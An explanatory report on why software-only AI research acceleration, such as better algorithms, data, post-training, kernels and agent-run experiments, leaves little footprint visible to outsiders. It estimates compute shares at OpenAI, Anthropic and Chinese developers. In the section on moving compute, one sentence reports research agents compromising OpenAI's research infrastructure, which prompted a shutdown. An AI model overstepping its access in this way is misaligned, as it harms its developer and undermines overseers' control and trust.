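# Why algorithmic and software-only AI research acceleration leaves little observable footprint

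## What can outsiders see of an AI developer's progress?

Software-only acceleration is a speed-up in artificial intelligence (AI) research that comes from better methods, without additional computer chips. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have always bought or rented more hardware while also looking for ways to get more out of the hardware they have. Recently, AI systems have taken over much of the software work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

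Outsiders can't easily judge how much algorithmic and software research is speeding up AI progress, because the best evidence (code, experiment logs and records of how chips were used) stays inside the companies. They have to rely on the observable footprint, which is everything an activity leaves that people outside the company can detect, such as buildings, power use, spending, releases and legal notices. Hiring and scientific publications give further hints, most of them indirect.

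### Training, inference and the two sources of progress

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights, and a training run is one such computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it learns skills such as solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful assistant.

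Inference means running a trained model to produce output. It happens when a customer asks a chatbot a question, and also when one of the developer's own staff instructs a research agent, an AI model that plans, codes, runs or analyses experiments with little human help.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a large model, it may be around 10^26. *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute Epoch AI tracks data centres, puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Assuming for illustration that the chips reach 40% of that peak, 10^26 operations would take roughly 16,000 H100s three months.

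A developer can improve its models by using more training compute or by improving the software. Software progress covers every improvement that does not come from using more compute. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, includes training algorithms, synthetic data, refinements after the main training and better use of compute at inference time. The gains from compute and software multiply, so researchers often combine them into one quantity, effective compute. Forethought estimates that the main delay in software progress is about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model, and notes that fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. By contrast, new chip designs take many months to reach production, and new chip factories take years.

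### One hardware project, from chip order to release

Epoch AI estimates that building a new site with a gigawatt of power for a developer's computers has a capital cost of $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. Spending on that scale is visible somewhere, though perhaps not under the developer's name. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, but their total spending is still visible. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

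Construction is the easiest stage to watch. Free satellite images show when crews clear the land and when the roofs go on. Sharper commercial images show the equipment that distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's analysts count the fans, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and use that to estimate how much electricity the computers inside can draw. They check the result against air-quality permits, which owners normally need because diesel generators pollute the air. The permit applications often give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Epoch AI found six sources on power for the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

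Outsiders also get plenty of warning, because data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The firm SemiAnalysis is another observer besides Epoch AI and sells a rival model to businesses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

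*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why outsiders can track chips more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Chips are physical goods that an observer can identify and count, and their supply chain has a few chokepoints. The other three are intangible and easy to share.

Outsiders' view of hardware still has large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Even when its analysts fully understand a site, they sometimes cannot tell which company uses it or how much of it that company uses, because the rental contracts are secret.

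The training run itself leaves a smaller footprint than one might expect. Thousands of chips work in step for about three months, so their power draw stays high and tends to rise and fall together. The utility that supplies the site might notice this, but satellite images would not show it. The run also doesn't have to fill the site. The 16,000 H100s of the earlier example need about 20 megawatts with their servers and networking, and somewhat under 30 with cooling, which is less than a fifth of what one Abilene building uses. Newer chips would need less power. The large trace comes from the building, and a developer that already has one can start another run of this size without new construction.

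A training run above 10^26 operations may leave another trace because it can bring legal duties. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic, says that figure served as the starting point for regulation under California's SB 53. The model's launch may leave one more trace, as customers use the model and independent testers publish scores.

### One software gain, from overnight experiment to release

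A developer might want a better data filter, the rule for deciding which web pages go into pretraining. One evening, a researcher asks a group of AI agents to improve on the current rule. The agents propose candidates, write the code, train a small model on the pages each one selects, and compare the results. By morning, the researcher has a report identifying the best one.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. That night's work included all of these steps, and none of them required a chip order, a building site or a permit, because the agents and the small models ran on machines the developer already had.

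The spending is too small for outsiders to find. In one project that Anthropic describes, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Anthropic spends that much about every fifteen seconds, at the rate You reports for the third quarter of 2026.

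The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, however, and the filter might likewise help a small model but do nothing for a large one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the remaining steps, in which researchers write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test an improvement at scale, catch bugs, and integrate the successful ideas into a core training run. Testing at scale takes substantial computing power, but a developer can divert it from other experiments, in which case its total computing use hardly changes.

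A developer can shift much of its computing between models while its total use stays steady. In August 2026, OpenAI placed security restrictions on work with Astra, one of its most advanced models. According to OpenAI's own records, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss. Total use in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed stayed largely unchanged, so an observer who could measure only that total would have missed the shift. The figures cover only those workloads and a single week, but the shift was much larger than a test of one data filter would cause.

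If the filter passes, the developer uses it in the next big training run, which it had planned anyway. The run uses the same chips for the same three months and draws the same power. The legal position does not change either, because a threshold set in operations does not depend on how well the developer chose its data. A good enough filter could even let the developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and so stay under the threshold.

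At release the gain finally reaches the public, as part of a model that performs better than the last one.

### No trace, or a trace nobody can read

Until the model is released, outsiders can find practically no trace of the filter. After release, anyone can measure the new model's scores, but nobody outside the developer can tell whether they come from the filter, a longer training run, more reinforcement learning or fifty small changes together. People often call both situations "invisible", though they need different remedies. Before release, outsiders need access or disclosure to learn that anything has happened, whereas afterwards they know that something has happened but lack a breakdown of its causes.

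Outsiders can mistake algorithmic gains for the effect of more compute, as they did with Anthropic's Claude models. In December 2026, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train these models, IT之家 reports. Most of those released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, some far fewer, and much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. Outsiders had access to the models but not to the training compute figures, which AI companies usually keep secret for competitive reasons.

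In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because dangerous models might soon need less compute than the monitors look for. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have used more. The wording does allow for that, so the disclosure does not settle how much compute the best models used. It does show that outsiders can overestimate compute and so miss software progress, since observers saw better models and assumed bigger runs.

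Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks, though informative about what a model can do, cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

Developers also choose whether and when to release a model, and it can be useful in research before the public sees it. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos Preview while access was still internal. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that most of the researchers it interviewed thought the companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, since investors reward a visible lead. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects that incentive to weaken if internal models come to drive most research, because a company would then gain more by keeping its best system away from rivals. In that case, agents could make improvements that go into training better agents without the company ever launching a model, and outsiders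 would see no trace of those improvements, instead of a trace they could not interpret.

### Three claims in one

The statement that software-only acceleration leaves little footprint bundles together three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. Software gains need no new hardware. For a single data filter this is plainly true. For a speed-up that lasts years it is much less certain, since ideas need experiments and experiments need chips. Davidson, who takes the prospect of runaway software progress seriously, told Transformer that limited compute was the strongest objection to it. OpenAI's figures cannot decide the matter: the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's available compute had also grown a great deal since 2025.

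2. The work fits inside existing clusters. This depends on how many agents a developer runs and how large their experiments are. Before June 2026 the agents in OpenAI's research organisation put in fewer hours than its people did. By mid-August they put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human one, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. Growth at that pace could stay hidden in a large fleet of chips for a while, but not indefinitely.

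3. The work looks like ordinary inference. An agent that reads logs and writes code for a researcher does the same kind of computation as a coding assistant that serves a customer. The small models that the agents train overnight are another matter, because that is training, and so the claim covers only part of the work. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could shift compute towards internal inference. To see such a shift, one needs a breakdown of compute by purpose, and a satellite image or an electricity bill does not contain one.

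## How can models improve without new hardware?

A training run's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Software improvements raise algorithmic efficiency, and therefore effective compute, without the extra chips or chip time needed to increase physical compute.

Suppose a developer repeats a run of 10^26 operations every year on the same machines, while its algorithms become six times as efficient each year, roughly the rate that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) infers from test scores. The last column continues the earlier example, in which 16,000 H100s took three months to perform 10^26 operations.

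| Year | Operations in the run | Efficiency | Effective compute | Operations needed for the original capability | H100s needed for that, over three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 1 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 6 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 36 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 440 |

After two years, without buying any hardware, the developer can either train a model that would once have taken 36 times its hardware or remake its original model with 440 chips that draw less than a megawatt. The larger model would once have required about 576,000 H100s drawing roughly a gigawatt, on a site that costs some $38 billion to build. The starting figure is realistic because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, according to the company's disclosure, and backslashN links to a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning.

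The two right-hand columns are less certain than the others because the gain from a method can depend on the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new architecture is worth only 1.1x in a run of 10^20 operations but 4x in a run of 10^25. So a developer that has gained a factor of 36 at full size may gain less in a small run, and need more than 440 chips to remake the old model.

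In practice, developers increase compute and improve software efficiency at the same time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts recent growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year and assumes that compute and software each accounted for half of AI progress.

Small improvements can combine into a sixfold gain without a breakthrough. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers often find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. Ten improvements of 1.2x multiply to a little over 6x.

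### Architecture, optimisers and settings

A model's architecture is the layout of its calculations. The optimiser is the rule that adjusts the weights after each batch of training text, and hyperparameters are settings the developer picks, such as the size of each adjustment. A better choice of any of these lets the model learn more from each operation. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each piece of text passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so the model can have more weights without doing more operations per step.

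*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that mixture-of-experts gave a two- to threefold gain and that five smaller changes together gave less than 1.5x. Its author, who admits to not being an expert, thinks all changes of this kind have yielded less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, on top of the Transformer, the architecture that today's large language models share. If that is right, either most of a sixfold yearly gain comes from data and post-training, or the sixfold estimate is too high.

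Agents can now look for such changes themselves. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra a small pretraining program and a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. The agents could run 100 experiments per search, each with at most ten minutes of training, or about 17 hours in total. They could rewrite the architecture, the optimiser and the training schedule, as long as the model's prediction error stayed below a fixed limit.

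In separate searches, the best results cut training time from 600 seconds to 210 and the text used from 399 million tokens (word fragments) to 152 million. The limit was slightly looser than the original program's score, which makes the improvements look larger. Still, a conventional search that could only adjust preset hyperparameters reduced the time only to 510 seconds, so most of the time saved came from rewriting the code.

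Chen and colleagues then ran a new search to combine the discoveries, and trained the resulting model for an hour. With the same number of operations, it reached a training loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.544, against 2.617 for the original program. The only physical change was to the text of a program on one chip. These models are tiny, and some of the discoveries may not work in a run a billion times larger.

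### Data selection and synthetic data

Better data makes training more efficient because less computation goes to text from which the model learns little. To improve the data, developers filter web pages, pay experts to write examples, or use a model to generate synthetic ones.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Training a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests now costs $73, roughly 600 times less, with nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open program for training small language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a possible breakdown of the reduction: 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from tuning the code to the machines, and 8x, the largest factor, from better data. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat uses a carefully selected collection of educational pages.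 The breakdown is a guess that fits the total, and the author did not check it in detail.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes a 2022 experiment with synthetic data. Language models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the models trained on the correct ones. The extra training took about 0.04% of the original training compute. Afterwards, the smallest model did better on a coding test than a model with 22 times its training compute but no extra training. The comparison favors the smallest model because the other had no special training in code.

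Filtered text, as in the earlier example, needs no extra chips. Synthetic data takes computation because a model has to write it, but that work is inference, which existing chips can do.

### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Post-training is everything that follows pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, so a developer can improve a model considerably without changing that loss.

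Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes how OLMoE Instruct, an open model, improved between its first and second versions. The average score on its developers' post-training tests rose from 35 to 48, though they left most of the pretraining unchanged.

By 2026, AI agents could run the whole post-training stage. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 received eight GPUs each, a small raw model called Qwen3-4B-Base, and no research advice. In 104 hours, the agents raised the model's average on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the vendor's instruction-following version. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, their model scored 48.2 and the vendor's 47.9. The project cost about $12,000, including GPU time at rental prices and the agents'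 inference.

The agents matched a commercial release mostly by combining known methods well. They trained the model on public examples of worked reasoning, applied reinforcement learning with a small change that one of them devised, merged the weights of each other's models, and trained the merged model on its own output. Zhou and colleagues had supplied starter code for most of these steps. Much of the public data came from stronger models, so some of the capability came from those models. All four agents chose the same collection of examples within the first hour and rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

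Post-training still uses chips. In reinforcement learning, the model runs inference to generate attempts at a task, and training then updates its weights based on those attempts. A large run can occupy a good part of a cluster, so some of the improvement may come from extra compute rather than a better training method.

### Methods that work at inference time

Developers can also improve a trained model's results without changing its weights. They can prompt the model to reason step by step, have it write many answers and pick the best, or put it inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and memory and splits a task among several copies of it.

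In 2023, Davidson and colleagues compared such methods with various kinds of fine-tuning on a single scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the plain model would have needed five times as much training compute to match the enhanced one. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20, while the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 1% would be $500,000.

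| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Toolformer: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
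| LATS, an agent scaffold | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on human examples and preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.31% | 1 |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on results that other researchers had published, often to promote a method. When extra training barely improves a test score, any method that does improve it gets a very large multiplier. For example, one of their fits for a maths benchmark gave a gain of 1,200,000. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 is based on human ratings, which its training aimed to improve. The multipliers describe single tasks, so they should not be used directly in the effective compute formula for a whole model.

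The inference column shows the added demand on hardware. A scaffold needs no training run, but it may use 80 times as much inference on the same question. When the developer's own research agents use the scaffold, the extra inference runs on machines the developer owns or rents and displaces other work.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents to estimate how much later enhancements could improve performance. In its example protocol, METR suggests leaving a safety margin for these improvements.

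Davidson and colleagues expected developers to keep finding and combining enhancements that require little compute, and they did. Developers first got models to reason step by step by adding a line to the prompt, and now train them to do it with reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time these reasoning models appeared and leading developers turned more to reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with better methods having helped, but we can't use it to separate their effect from that of the extra compute developers put into them.

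### Faster kernels and better scheduling

A kernel is a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two large grids of numbers. A faster kernel usually barely changes the number of operations in a training run, but the chips waste less time and might reach 50% of their peak speed instead of the 40% assumed in the earlier example. Better scheduling has a similar effect across a fleet because fewer machines sit idle. Such gains increase physical compute in the effective compute formula, even without new chips.

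The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind introduced on 14 May 2025. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which versions to build on.

Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are half idle. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing which machine gets a job. The rule is a formula only a few lines long, and it recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, so the same machines get slightly more done. It had been in production for over a year when Google announced it. A 0.7% gain would be hard to detect anyway, so the delay is little evidence about whether a large acceleration could also stay hidden.

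AlphaEvolve also sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%, or about a day on a three-month run. It sped up FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%. It also proposed a hardware change, which removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming version of Google's own AI chip. Google has to manufacture the chip before it benefits from that change.

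A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a core part of Google's infrastructure. In two days, the agent found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud, which opened it to general use in July 2026.

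Anthropic has reported much larger speed-ups on a small test. With each new release, the company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

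Such a factor would not carry over to a frontier training run, where engineers have already removed most of the waste. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives rough guesses of a 20x gain from tuning if the first version of the code was careless, but perhaps 3x many months later. Chips that already reach 40% of their peak speed can go at most 2.5 times faster, however good the kernels get, so gains of this kind can't keep multiplying for years on the same machines.

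### Why a method costs so little to use

Finding a method can take hundreds of experiments, and a sustained search may need more hardware, but using the method afterwards takes much less compute. In *AutoScientists* (2026), nine agents worked on nanochat's training code with a single H100. They tried about 75 versions and kept seven improvements, which lowered the model's error from 0.998 to 0.978 bits per byte of text. That drop is about twenty times the random variation between runs. The seven improvements fit into one script, so anyone who has the original code can add the script and get the whole gain in one five-minute training run.

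The other gains are equally compact: a list of web pages to keep, a program that scores attempts, a sentence in a prompt, a formula for ranking machines. A developer copies the new version over the old one. Prompts, scaffolds, kernels and scheduling rules can take effect the same day, and post-training can start from an existing model. A new architecture or data filter has to wait for the next large training run.

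Such compact recipes are also hard to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that governments can restrict access to advanced chips through export controls and licensing. Those measures are harder to apply to Google's scheduling formula, which is short enough to send in a text message.

A recipe does not work everywhere, though. Engineers often have to redo a kernel when a new generation of chips arrives.

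## How much of an existing cluster does automated research use?

Using a finished recipe takes little compute, but finding one requires running experiments and agents on chips that could be used for other work. Whether outsiders could notice this research depends partly on its share of the developer's total compute use.

### Where the R&D compute goes

R&D compute covers experiments, data generation, research agents and training, but not serving customers. At the three companies with usable figures, most of it went to work other than the final training run that produces the released model.

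Epoch AI estimated a breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Press reports based on documents OpenAI had shown to investors gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI's accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts 2024 spending on research compute at $2 billion and on all R&D compute at about $5 billion.

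Epoch AI's analysts then estimated the cost of the final training runs. They think GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a cost of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million. Adding GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo, the o-series reasoning models and some smaller models brings the total to about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute spending.

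These inputs are uncertain. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. For GPT-4.5, multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. But even with the higher figure, final runs would account for only about a quarter of R&D spending.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The two companies also publish most of their models, which makes the training compute easier to estimate. Denain and Wu matched each year of spending to the models released a quarter later, and turned operations into dollars with this formula:

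cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that a run achieves. H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, have a peak of about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^24 operations on them needs 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu did not know the true utilisation or price, so for pretraining they used ranges centred on 15% to 35% and $1.50 to $3. The same run could then cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations to see how much the totals varied.

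Final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai, and 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), which is somewhat too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Three companies is a small sample, but final runs were a minority of R&D compute spending at all of them, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

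The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before a big run, and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu caution against treating a share of spending as a share of operations. Experiments crash, wait for one another and leave chips idle during debugging, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

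The final training run behind a named model, which outsiders try to estimate and regulators set thresholds for, is a small part of the research. If OpenAI had moved a tenth of its other 2024 R&D spending to research agents, the amount would have nearly equaled the cost of its final training runs.

### Research against customers

The next division is between R&D and serving customers. Epoch AI has compiled it for Anthropic in 2025 and for the two Chinese companies.

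The best evidence for 2026 is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files in the United States before offering shares to the public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to R&D, and an estimated less than a third went to serving Claude users.

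| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | | | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than $3 billion | most |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
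| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Some rows rest on better evidence than others. Anthropic's 2025 figures are near-final projections from the news site The Information, and Epoch AI had to infer the cost of serving customers from a gross margin. A share-offering filing is better evidence because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors there.

R&D used at least half of the compute in every row, so a developer usually has a large pool of research compute in which a new activity can grow by displacing older ones. The split can also change quickly. OpenAI's R&D share fell by about a third in one year, while its total compute grew several times over.

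### What the agents themselves use

In November 2026, OpenAI published its second report on how research agents are changing work inside the company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated tasks without help when the task would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

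OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the rise may come from better choices about which jobs to hand over. Results also varied widely around the averages. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed 75% of the time on complex inference code.

Success rates don't tell us how much hardware the agents occupy. For that, the more useful number is the $2,400 of agent use a day that OpenAI gives for its median researcher in October, at the list prices customers pay. Suppose OpenAI has 1,000 researchers, a number assumed here only for the arithmetic, and that they work 250 days a year:

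1,000 × $2,400 × 250 = $600 million

OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, by Epoch AI's account. The agents would take 1.2% of that.

The calculation has two obvious faults, which bias it in opposite directions. One is that it uses the median in place of the mean, and a few very heavy users can raise the mean far above the median. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Those two figures alone imply a mean of at least $940. If use follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution that often fits incomes, the mean was closer to six times the median. Udinmwen writes that by the November report, top researchers were using $23,000 a day.

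List prices also overstate what the agents cost OpenAI, because they include its own profit margin. Epoch AI considered a 50% margin on inference plausible for OpenAI in 2024. The margin may be higher in 2026, which would make the agents even cheaper for OpenAI to run.

| Case | Yearly value | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Every researcher at the October median, list price | $600 million | 1.2% |
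| The same, at half the list price | $300 million | 0.6% |
| Mean use six times the median, list price | $3.6 billion | 7.2% |
| Tenfold use, list price | $6 billion | 12% |
| Tenfold use, at half the list price | $3 billion | 6% |

Even tenfold use would leave close to nine-tenths of the budget for everything else, but it would no longer be a small item within research. If R&D still takes half of OpenAI's compute, $6 billion is about 24% of that half, more than twice the share that final training runs took in 2024.

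Tenfold growth may not be far off. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a trend to the list-price value of agent use. The rise from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October is consistent with monthly doubling. At that rate, use grows tenfold in a little over three months, and three more months would bring the bill to the whole $50 billion. Long before then, OpenAI would have to slow the growth, make the agents cheaper to run or find more chips.

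The $2,400 also excludes the chips used by any training experiments the agents launch. It is the price of the agents' own inference, which covers reading, planning and coding. An agent can use very few tokens to write a short script that starts a week-long run on a thousand chips. OpenAI's September breakdown of agent output suggests this matters, because research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and kept growing, and monitoring of runs also grew notably. The table therefore shows the size of the new activity, automated research labour, but not of all the research that this labour starts.

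### Moving compute without changing the total

A company that rents chips on a long contract pays for them whether they serve customers, train a model or sit idle. Its engineers give more of them to research agents by changing the priorities in the scheduling software. Machines that were serving customers finish their current requests, then take new ones from the research queue. If the agents run on the same model that customers use, the machines don't have to load new weights.

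Reassigning chips in an existing cluster to automated research leaves the rent and the building unchanged, and the electricity bill barely changes because the chips keep doing the same kind of work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Moving 12% of them, the share in the tenfold case, would reassign about 209,000 H100-equivalents without any hardware deliveries.

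The company using a data centre sometimes changes. SpaceX expanded its data centres quickly and now rents some of the capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google.

A developer can do this only within limits. Large training runs need thousands of chips with very fast links between them, so a scattered set of inference machines is a poor substitute for a training cluster. Agents are easier to place, because each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips.

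Security rules can also slow the move. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company shut down part of its training system on 20 July 2026 and restored it with tight restrictions. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Other models replaced Astra almost completely only in August, after the teams had adapted. OpenAI concluded that restricted compute remains valuable and that researchers will find other uses for it.

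A developer that took chips from customers to run its agents would give up a lot of revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, against $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If less than a third of that expense served customers, each dollar spent serving them brought in more than five dollars of revenue. Customers would also complain about slow responses or tighter usage limits. Taking the chips from less promising experiments costs less and attracts much less attention.

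Compute spending is also a poor guide to the number of chips. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure expense fell in the third quarter of 2026, which Anthropic attributed mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. An observer who saw only total spending might have mistaken some of that price increase for extra research.

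### Subtracting the customers

An outsider could perhaps infer a developer's R&D compute by estimating its total compute and subtracting what its customers need. If that remainder grew much faster than the customer business, it would be a warning sign.

To do this properly, an outsider needs to know how many chips of each kind the developer uses, how many tokens customers send and receive on each model, and how much chip time a token takes. Chip time per token depends on the size of the model, the number of requests that share a chip and the quality of the kernels, all of which developers keep secret. The outsider also has to guess how much spare capacity the developer holds for busy hours.

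One shortcut is to use money instead of tokens. Revenue multiplied by one minus the gross margin is roughly the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI used this method for Anthropic in 2025, when revenue of $4.5 billion at a 40% margin implied $2.7 billion in inference costs.

We can test the shortcut on 2026 because Anthropic's filing gives revenue, total compute expense and an approximate answer, but the margin has to come from another source. According to the trade magazine R&D World, SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to more than 70%, and later put the margin on one model, Opus 4.8, above 85%.

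With the old margin of 38%, serving customers would have cost $10.1 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill. At 70%, serving costs $4.9 billion and leaves $4.1 billion for everything else. At 85%, it costs $2.4 billion and leaves $6.5 billion. The split that Downing reports implies a remainder of at least $6 billion, so only the 85% margin fits. An outsider who settled on 70%, a reasonable guess in May, would have underestimated other computing over six months by at least $1.9 billion, which is three times the yearly agent bill in the first row of the table above.

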